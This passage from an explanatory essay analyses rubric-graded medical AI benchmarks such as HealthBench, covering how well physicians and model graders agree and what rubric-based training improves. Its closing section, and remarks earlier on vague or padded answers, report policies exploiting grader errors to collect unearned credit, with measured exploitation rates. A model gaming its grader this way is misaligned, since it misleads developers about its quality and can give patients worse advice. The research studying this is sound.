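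The researchers checked whether a grader using the rubric would reproduce the clinician's choice. They had the grader score both notes three times and accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. A failure could be the grader's fault as much as the clinician's, but the result suggests even an expert's rubric needs testing before anyone trains on it. The test is also fairly lenient, since a rubric can pass while missing an error that appears in both notes.

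A cheaper approach is to give a model a good answer and have it extract the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics this way for about 20,000 medical questions, and the bicarbonate rubric is one of them. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question and told GPT-4o that the reference answer was "not necessarily exhaustive", but it still turned the reference's 150 milliequivalents into a criterion worth 5 points. A rubric written this way can inherit the problems of its reference answer. The model also has to anticipate mistakes that the reference doesn't mention, and only 13% of the criteria in this dataset describe pitfalls.

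A model can also write the rubric from the question alone, but the criteria then draw only on what the model learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that retrieves medical evidence before writing the rubric. Its rubrics covered more of the key clinical points than rubrics generated directly, and were better at separating good answers from slightly flawed ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) gives the model existing rubrics for similar questions as examples. This also improved the rubrics, but they still fell short of human-written ones.

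Shah and colleagues compared the clinicians' rubrics with ones that OpenAI's o3 wrote from the same consultation transcripts and patient records, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. They ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the earlier versions of the software, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. For later versions, agreement was 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and o3, and 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians.

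These figures are less impressive for the model than they look. A tau of 0.4 means two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order (ignoring ties), so the clinicians' agreement with each other is a low bar. By then the median note scored about 95%, which left few differences to rank, and Shah and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to this. The rubrics also measured how faithfully a note recorded a consultation, which can be checked against a transcript and is easier to judge than whether advice to a patient is sound.

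In medical question answering, giving the rubric writer a good reference answer seems to matter more than having a physician write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on three kinds of rubric. Policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, similar to the 35.9% for those trained on rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Policies trained on rubrics a model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0%.

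## How well do physicians and model graders judge medical answers?

A language model assigned the HealthBench scores that Gunjal and colleagues reported. Those scores are informative only if the model grades medical answers roughly as a physician would, and if physicians agree with one another.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

Each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply. According to an online summary of *HealthBench*, a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations. Others came from physicians trying to make models fail, or from common health searches. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and 26 specialties. They sorted the conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, depth of response, uncertainty, communication suited to the user's expertise, missing context, global health, and work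 with health data.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria.

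Each criterion also belongs to a category, such as accuracy or completeness, so the total can be broken down by category. Agnoli and colleagues used this breakdown to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on 3,611 of the questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They lost more points through omissions than through errors, scoring 21.6% for completeness and 54.2% for accuracy.

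### What the agreement figure measures

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge model replies against 34 "consensus" criteria, validated by several physicians and used across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the results. The dataset holds 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

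Raw agreement is a poor measure here because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A grader that answered "met" every time, without reading anything, would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore reported *macro-F1*. For the verdict "met", let TP be the number of cases in which grader and physician both chose it, FP the number in which only the grader did, and FN the number in which only the physician did. Then

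F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The same calculation gives an F1 for "not met", and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same protocol, notes that macro-F1 gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is much rarer.

Here are two made-up graders on 100 cases, of which a physician marked 77 "met" and 23 "not met".

| | Always answers "met" | Reads the replies |
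|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the physician's "met" | 77 of 77 | 66 of 77 |
| Agrees with the physician's "not met" | 0 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 79% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709, about the same as the second grader's. GPT-4.1 may have made a different mix of errors, since other mixes can produce the same score. But the example shows that a grader with a macro-F1 of 0.71 can mark as met 10 of the 23 criteria that a physician marked as failed.

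OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1, used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random 3,000 of the physicians' examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports the opposite result from a similar check on 52 overlapping cases from the English data, with 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders and 0.728 between physicians. OpenAI's "about as well" seems fair, but neither result supports a claim that the grader is better than a physician.

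A grader can agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another and still have room to improve. Suppose every case had a right verdict and each physician independently found it 87% of the time. Two physicians would then agree in about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²), close to the observed rate. A perfect grader would agree with each physician 87% of the time, while one that agreed only 77% of the time would make about as many mistakes as a single physician. The assumption is too simple, because some cases probably have no right verdict, but it explains why checking a grader against single opinions understates how accurate a good grader could be.

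The Japanese results fit this explanation. Two physicians who judged the same 911 items had a macro-F1 of 0.756 with each other, while the chosen grader reached about 0.85 against the benchmark's final labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the majority vote of three senior physicians as its reference for the same reason, but it still compares the grader with the reviewers. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average.

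Macro-F1 also ignores differences that matter for a reward. It counts a wrong verdict on a 10-point danger sign the same as one on a 1-point matter of tone, and it counts scattered mistakes the same as repeated ones, although repeated ones are more dangerous in training. OpenAI's check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. It doesn't directly show how accurately GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria each written for a single conversation, such as the one about warfarin. Agreement on whether a reply meets a criterion also doesn't show that the criterion is medically sound.

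### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that physicians disagree because some are strict and others lenient. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty didn't explain much of the disagreement either, since no two specialties differed reliably.

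The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether a reply passed, but only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed about it, so rewording the worst criteria would probably not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance in verdicts to the individual case and treat it as mostly noise in judgement. That seems too pessimistic, because their model has no separate term for the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't.

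Disagreement was highest on whether a reply should have asked for more context (30.0% of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest on how replies expressed uncertainty (19.2%). The disagreement on emergency referrals is concerning because parents most need accurate grading in emergencies.

HealthBench labels some conversations as uncertain because the user left something out or wrote ambiguously, and others because medicine has no settled answer. Missing or ambiguous information raised the odds of physicians disagreeing by a factor of about 2.5, while unsettled medicine had no measurable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). For example, if the parent with the feverish two-year-old never mentions whether the child is drinking, one physician may assume that she is and another that she isn't, and they will judge the same reply differently. People who write test cases could prevent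 some of this disagreement by including the missing detail, although this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Disagreements over single criteria also change a reply's total score. In *JHealthBench-L*, the total scores from two physicians' verdicts on the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. That is more than the 0.2 between neighbouring replies in the GRPO example with four replies to the parent. GRPO would remove the difference if one physician were simply harsher on every reply. But strictness explains so little of the disagreement that two physicians would probably often rank the replies differently as well.

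Broad ratings also produce a lot of disagreement. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians rate 250 outputs in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and recognition of uncertainty. The outputs included answers to health questions from Reddit, images and videos, answers to pharmacy questions, and letters between doctors. For each area, the clinicians rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that the output was satisfactory, or marked the area "not applicable".

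Pairs of clinicians chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of task. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree" raised the figures to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians felt rather than which side they took. That is a reasonable reading, but pairs still chose different broad categories for 20–41% of ratings. Some of those differences were about whether an area applied at all, rather than whether the advice was acceptable.

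The instructions may have contributed, because clinicians had to imagine an expert's answer before rating the output. Afterwards, 8 of the 15 said they had been only "somewhat confident" of doing this well. Graders using HealthBench's criteria at least don't have to imagine an answer first.

### Checking graders against stronger models

Physicians are too expensive to check every grader a developer might use in training. Mahmoud and colleagues instead checked graders against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the panel's members and some of the graders with medical experts. The first column of figures below gives agreement with the panel's majority vote on medical answers. The second gives macro-F1 against the experts' verdicts, multiplied by 100.

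| Grader | Agreement with the panel | Macro-F1 against medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 95.3–97.2% (each against the other two) | 79.7–80.9 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | – |

With science experts included, the panel members' scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as within the range of agreement between human raters on HealthBench and a similar benchmark. The scores are higher than GPT-4.1's 0.709 on HealthBench (70.9 on the same scale), but the answers and criteria were different, so this difference does not show that graders have improved.

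The two columns use different measures and different answers, so the difference between their numbers is meaningless. Still, the panel members agree closely with one another and much less closely with physicians. Three models that learned from much the same text may well share mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct. The choice of reference also affects how far a weak grader trails a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini is about 9 points behind GPT-OSS-120B when the panel is the reference, and about 4 points behind when physicians are.

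The comparison with experts has two other limits. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are much older than the models developers now train. The criteria also all had positive weights, so the comparison tests how well graders recognise content that should be there, but not how well they apply a criterion that deducts points for a dangerous recommendation.

The table does support using cheaper graders, since GPT-OSS-120B matched the medical experts as well as the panel's members did. Beyond some level, extra capability seems not to help a grader decide whether an answer contains a listed item, but Qwen3-30B-A3B is well below that level.

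### When models outscore the people who write the criteria

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, some from scratch and some by editing model replies. Editing raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, and the replies physicians wrote without help scored lowest. Editing no longer improved replies from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. According to The Decoder, unedited replies from those two models scored higher than physicians' replies.

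As OpenAI acknowledged, physicians don't normally answer patients in chat messages, so the format was unfamiliar to them. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own replies. *JHealthBench-L* deals with such cases by reporting a model's rank under a second grader whenever the first comes from the same developer. An edit can also be useful without raising the score. Cutting three distracting paragraphs may well help the patient, but it earns points only if a criterion covers the distraction.

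In April 2026, OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a harder test based on clinicians' own work. It uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. The tasks cover advice on patients' care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. For comparison, physicians from the relevant specialty answered every task, with unlimited time and access to the web.

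| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores. GPT-5.4 alone scored 4.4 points higher than the physicians, and GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' workspace scored another 10.9 points higher. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the 10.9-point gain comes from the workspace and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

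The test doesn't represent ordinary use. OpenAI chose the cases from a pool of 15,079 and included those that were difficult for its own recent models at about 3.5 times their natural rate. In about a third of the cases, physicians were looking for weaknesses. This selection should have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models relative to everyone else's, so it probably doesn't explain why those models outscored physicians.

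Concerns about OpenAI's other roles are harder to dismiss. It built the test from physicians' conversations with its own product, chose the cases, organised the rubric writing and published the first results for that product. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* also describes how OpenAI uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure its models' progress. A developer that keeps choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a test will tend to get a model that suits the test, even if nobody trains on its questions. However, OpenAI published the data, so others can repeat the measurements, and it points out that its models also lead two outside evaluations, MedHELM and Medmarks.

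Length also complicates the comparison, because if the models wrote longer answers than the physicians, they had more chances to mention something on the list. LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *HealthBench Professional*, gives a length-adjusted score as the standard measure, with GPT-5.6 Sol first at 60.5. The Decoder's account of the April results mentions no adjustment, so it is unclear whether the physicians' 43.7 includes one.

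Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the points on a checklist written by other physicians, which is perhaps the strangest result in the table. Their answers may have been poor, but the score could also reflect how the checklist was made. Several physicians working over three phases will think of more points than one physician includes in a reply, and a specialist may leave out points that a colleague already knows. The models' lead over physicians therefore shows that the models covered more of a pooled checklist, but it doesn't by itself show that their advice was better.

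Defenders of rubrics can cite this in their favour, because people can often recognise a good point they would not have thought to make, and a rubric records such points from several people. A physician who forgot to ask about kidney function can still agree that a good reply asks about it. The grader also doesn't need more medical skill than the policy, because it only has to find the listed items in the text. The result for GPT-OSS-120B gives this some support, although the answers in that experiment came from old models. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher who works on MedHELM called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

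The opposing argument is that a rubric cannot reward anything its writers failed to list. A model gets no credit for a correct and important point that none of the physicians considered, and it loses points if that point contradicts an outdated criterion. Errors the physicians did not foresee, like the false claim about potassium in the bicarbonate example, do not lower its score. Agnoli and colleagues examined Google overviews whose rubric anticipated a specific harmful or inaccurate claim and found such a claim in 22.2% of them, but this figure leaves out any that the physicians had not foreseen.

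Clinicians who work with rubrics have noticed some of these gaps. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians checked rubrics for software that works inside patient records, spending a median of 18 minutes on each case. Their median confidence that the rubrics captured what "correct" should mean was 4 out of 5. But one found the rubrics "very generic", mostly on treatment plans, and patients' emotions were hard to put into criteria. A policy trained on such rubrics would get little reward for responding well to a frightened parent.

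The first argument fits current test scores better. The best models score near 60, so they still miss or get wrong much of what physicians listed, and the list can still separate better answers from worse ones. The second argument matters more as scores rise, but it already applies to any answer that meets all its criteria, because that answer gets full marks whether the rest of its text is excellent, padded or false. One way to check both arguments is to have clinicians compare the answers without a rubric.

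### Crises that HealthBench hardly covers

Even with a good grader, a benchmark can't test how a model handles kinds of conversations it doesn't include. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as being about mental health. The count used OpenAI's classification, which the researchers validated against human review.

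Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of these conversations (about 89), suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders for 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis for 0.9% (about 3). In such conversations a model may have to recognise an ambiguous disclosure, avoid reinforcing a harmful belief and know when to direct someone to human crisis support. Three conversations are too few to show whether a model can do this for people with psychosis.

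The analysis also compared several systems' mental health scores with their overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations. The differences were small, from −0.034 to +0.047, and don't show that any system is much worse at mental health than at the rest of medicine. But a mental health average based largely on postpartum depression is little evidence of how systems handle suicidal crises, so the researchers recommend that benchmarks report results by subgroup and type of failure.

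Failing on the rarest of these topics would barely change the overall score. If a model went from full marks to zero on all three conversations about psychosis, its HealthBench score would fall by 0.06 percentage points.

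## What does training on rubrics improve in medical models?

Several research groups have trained small open models on rubric rewards and raised their HealthBench scores well above their starting points. In the experiment with the most detailed breakdown, completeness improved most. Tests with fixed answers provide much less evidence, because the researchers measured progress in medicine mainly with the same kind of checklist they had used for training.

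### Rubrics compared with simpler rewards

Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In their main experiment, they trained it on about 20,000 medical prompts with model-written rubrics and tested it on the HealthBench conversations. In a smaller experiment, they trained it on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, so that they could also test physician-written rubrics as a reward. The table gives the scores from the smaller experiment.

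| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain Likert score, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Likert score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The plain Likert grader sees only the question and the response. Giving it a reference answer raised the trained policy's score by 7.8 points, compared with 8.1 for a rubric written without a reference answer and 12.0 for a rubric written from one. Apparently, a grader needs something concrete to check a response against, and a good reference answer provides most of the benefit of a rubric.

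Training models to imitate expert answers came last among the methods compared. Physicians' unaided replies also scored low in OpenAI's comparison, so a model that copies experts may copy their omissions.

In their abstract, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over the plain Likert score, based on the main experiment. The same comparison gives 50% in the table above, but only about 10% in another set of runs with the same grader (27.9% against 25.3%). The improvement over the reference-based rating matters more to a developer who already has reference answers. It is 4.2 points in the table, or 13% in relative terms.

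The smaller differences in the table mean little. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference-based rating, but the lead is only 0.3 points, and the table has no confidence intervals. Two of their runs with apparently identical settings scored 35.9% and 37.2%. If repeating a run can change the score by 1.3 points, neither that lead nor the 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over physicians' rubrics is evidence of an advantage.

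They also removed parts of the rubrics to see what mattered.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without the pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Without labels such as "Essential" | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the pitfalls made no difference, which is worrying because they are the criteria meant to catch mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes matter. Their instructions to the rubric writer may also have contributed, since each pitfall had to start with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and could deduct only one or two points. A "Does not mention" pitfall often repeats a positive criterion, as the one in the bicarbonate rubric does.

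Rubrics from a small model worked nearly as well as rubrics from GPT-4o. Among rubrics written without reference answers, GPT-4o's produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the policy, produced one that scored 31.9%, 8 points more than the policy trained with plain Likert scores. Qwen-7B-Instruct probably had little medical knowledge that the policy lacked. GPT-4o-mini had more, but it graded both this run and the plain Likert run. Much of the gain therefore probably came from making the grader check for particular items, which taught the policy to include them.

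Rubrics also seem to help weak graders. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 physician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. With a rubric, graders of every size picked the better answer more often, and the smallest improved most. But the researchers had removed worse versions that contained dangerous advice, so the test doesn't show whether a rubric helps a grader notice danger. They also trained policies using graders of different sizes. Policies trained with rubrics scored 4.7 points higher than those trained with plain Likert scores when the grader had 7 billion parameters, but only 0.1 points higher when it had 14 billion.

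GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, and it credits a fair number of criteria it shouldn't. The test used physicians' criteria, which is a real safeguard in the main experiment, where a model wrote the training rubrics. But it doesn't protect against the grader's errors. If GPT-4o-mini tends to accept a vague mention as meeting a criterion, a policy can learn to write vague mentions and gain extra points in both training and the test.

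### A small model that outscores GPT-4.1

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used a different model for the final grading. The team started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 2,082 Chinese dialogues between doctors and patients. For each dialogue, a retrieval system found the most similar HealthBench conversations and criteria. DeepSeek-R1 used these as examples to write 5 to 25 new criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did most of the grading during development. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official grader, scored the final test on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

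The best version first imitated answers from Baichuan-M2, a medical model eight times its size, and then trained on the rubric rewards. The table compares it with its earlier stages and GPT-4.1. All figures are percentages.

| | Before training | After imitation | After rubric training | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 7.0 | 11.4 | 27.2 | 13.2 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 0 |
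| Context awareness | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 70.6 |

Rubric training also worked without the imitation stage, with a total score of 21.6. (The paper's text gives 20.3, which matches the score from the development grader.) The imitation stage added several points, and that gain depended on a stronger medical model.

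The model improved on every theme, and its score on emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 36.1. Completeness rose by 34 points and accuracy by 8, but communication quality fell by 13. Wang and colleagues report that their rubrics tend to encourage wordier answers. The 4-billion-parameter model has a higher total score than GPT-4.1, but the breakdown suggests that its advantage is narrow. Its answers are far more complete than GPT-4.1's and about as accurate, but it communicates much less well and is worse at following instructions.

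In this experiment, the choice of model to write the rubrics mattered a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, policies trained on rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 to 21, compared with 10 to 12 for rubrics from GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-Chat. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores with GPT-5-Chat's rubrics to that model's safety restrictions, but this explanation is a guess.

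The choice of grader affected the score almost as much as training did. GPT-4.1 gave the untrained model a score of 7.0 and Qwen2.5-72B gave it 24.4, a difference of about 17 points. Imitation and rubric training together raised the model's score by 20 points. Scores from different HealthBench experiments are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced them.

Another problem is that the policy trained on criteria modelled on the ones later used to score it. The examples shown to DeepSeek-R1 came from HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, which include the 1,000 in the Hard test. Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 not to copy the examples, and the training dialogues came from elsewhere, so the policy didn't train on the test questions.

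### General criteria drawn from HealthBench

Two other groups each replaced conversation-specific rubrics with a short general list. These lists came from HealthBench's rubrics, unlike the generic criteria that Gunjal and colleagues tried.

One list is Health-SCORE, the 29 reusable criteria that Yang and colleagues made from the HealthBench conversations about health data. Two experts checked 500 of the decisions about which original criteria to group together and agreed with 95%. Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using an average of about 11 of the 29 criteria per conversation. As baselines, they trained the same models on one general criterion, five general criteria, model-written rubrics, or HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics. The HealthBench test scores were based on physician-written criteria, not the 29.

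On unseen conversations about health data, Health-SCORE did better than the general criteria and the model-written rubrics, and about as well as the conversation-specific ones. It also did best on HealthBench Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark whose rubrics cover safety and effectiveness. The CSEDB result is the most useful because that benchmark's criteria don't come from HealthBench. But Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the ranking would change in a second run.

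Choosing the relevant criteria was essential. Each pair of figures compares using all 29 criteria with using only the selected ones.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, health data | 5.1% → 34.5% | 27.9% → 41.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 0% → 10.2% | 7.3% → 19.6% |
| CSEDB | 26.3% → 41.8% | 39.3% → 47.6% |

Unusually, the training method also puts the selected criteria in the policy's prompt. Yang and colleagues found that adding these criteria to the prompts of GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 raised their scores too, even though these models had not been trained on Health-SCORE.

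Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used only 13 general criteria, also built from HealthBench's rubrics. Their grader was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, rather than a stronger model. It compared the policy's answers in pairs. For each criterion, an answer's reward was the share of the other answers it beat.

Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 50 steps. The newest one gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the parent, and three criteria are in use. One reply beats 5 of the other 7 on the newest criterion, and 3 and 6 of them on the older two. Its reward is

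½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 6/7 ≈ 0.68.

The next table shows the improvement over the untrained model on all of HealthBench and on the part that uses only the consensus criteria.

| Reward | All of HealthBench | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric without a curriculum | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Conversation-specific rubrics | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| Curriculum with absolute scores | +13.40% | +23.87% |
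| Curriculum with pairwise comparisons | +14.60% | +25.38% |

On HealthBench as a whole, the full method scores only about one percentage point higher than training with conversation-specific rubrics. The curriculum accounts for most of the gain over an ordinary rubric reward. The pairwise comparisons add little, which Motwani and colleagues attribute to health criteria, such as whether a response lists a drug's side effects, being fairly easy to judge one response at a time.

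The much larger lead on the consensus criteria has two possible explanations. Motwani and colleagues describe those criteria as less noisy, so a real improvement may show up more clearly. The consensus criteria are also general, applying to many conversations, and the policy had trained on 13 general criteria from the same benchmark. It may have gained most there because those test criteria were most similar to the training criteria.

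A similar doubt applies to Health-SCORE's results on the HealthBench tests. Physicians make many of the same demands across conversations, and a good summary of those demands may capture what patients need, but it also captures what earns points on HealthBench.

### Tests with fixed answers

Longer or more thorough responses don't score higher on a test with fixed answers, so a gain there is harder to attribute to covering more points. Gunjal and colleagues trained a separate policy with rubrics on about 20,000 science prompts and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They shuffled the answer options and averaged the results of ten runs. The rubric-trained policy's accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the policy trained on plain Likert scores.

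This shows that rubric training can improve results other than rubric scores, but the gain was modest and the model was trained on physics, chemistry and biology. The main medical results in all four experiments are rubric scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the reverse case by giving HealthBench Hard to five models trained for medical exams. These included two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, whose exam results had improved with rewards for matching a reference diagnosis. All five scored 0, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training data that consisted mostly of structured questions and answers. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of similar size, also scored 0, so exam training may not have made the models worse at giving advice. HealthBench reports negative totals as 0, so the scores could hide sizeable differences between the models.

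Exam scores and rubric scores evidently don't always improve together. Giving the same policy a medical exam before and after rubric training would be an easy way to learn more, especially with the answer options removed. A clear rise in its score would suggest that the policy had become better at retrieving or applying medical facts. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because a model can give better advice by making better use of its existing knowledge.

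### Learning medicine or learning the list

Three of these findings suggest that the policies mostly learned what to mention. Gunjal and colleagues got most of their gain with rubrics written by a model no bigger than the policy. Motwani and colleagues used the starting version of the policy as the grader, so no stronger model supplied medical knowledge during training. Yang and colleagues improved GPT-5's score just by putting general criteria in its prompt, which gave it no medical knowledge beyond what those criteria contain.

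But knowing what to mention is a large part of giving good advice. A model that can name every danger sign in an exam but leaves them out of its reply doesn't help the parent. Omissions were the bigger problem in the Google overviews that Agnoli and colleagues scored. If rubric training fixes them, patients could benefit even without the model learning new facts.

Unless a rubric penalises padding, a policy that has learned to list every possible warning can score the same as one that has learned to choose the relevant ones. Asked about the two-year-old, a selective policy picks out the few signs that matter for a feverish toddler and puts them first. An exhaustive policy adds a long list of warnings to almost any health question, with the relevant signs somewhere in it. Both answers meet the criterion "tells the parent to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake", so both earn the same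 points for it.

Gains on a benchmark with different authors, such as CSEDB, make it less likely that a policy has merely learned what HealthBench rewards. But exhaustive answers would score well on almost any checklist, so they could also produce those gains. Wang and colleagues report a 13-point fall in communication quality, which is what one would expect if the policy had become more exhaustive. The 8-point rise in accuracy looks like better medicine, but it could also come from longer answers, because an accuracy criterion can award points for stating a correct fact and a longer answer has room for more of them.

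## Do models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes?

A rising rubric score can mean that a policy is giving better answers, or that it is collecting credit it hasn't earned. The two are hard to tell apart when one model grades both the training answers and the test answers, as GPT-4o-mini did for Gunjal and colleagues. Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, used one grader to supply the reward during training and then had their panel of three leading models judge the policy's answers against the same criteria. The questions, answers, criteria and weights are identical, so any gap between the two scores comes from the graders' verdicts. (An incomplete rubric can also mislead training when the grader applies it accurately, but this comparison leaves that problem aside.)

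### Measuring false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and another used the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A second pair of runs used the same two graders with science questions.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader marks it "met" now but marked it "not met" 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is

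(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Here is a made-up example for one reply to the parent of the feverish two-year-old.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Grader at step 75 | Grader at step 100 | Panel members who say "met" at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care if the child is hard to wake | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
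| Offer small drinks often | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Paracetamol dose for the child's weight | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| How long such fevers usually last | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Asks whether the child is drinking | 1 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The dose criterion, which has a weight of 3, is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. Counting every criterion that a majority rejects would raise the rate to 5/9, or 56%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. The actual calculation adds up the weights over all 300 questions.

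| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

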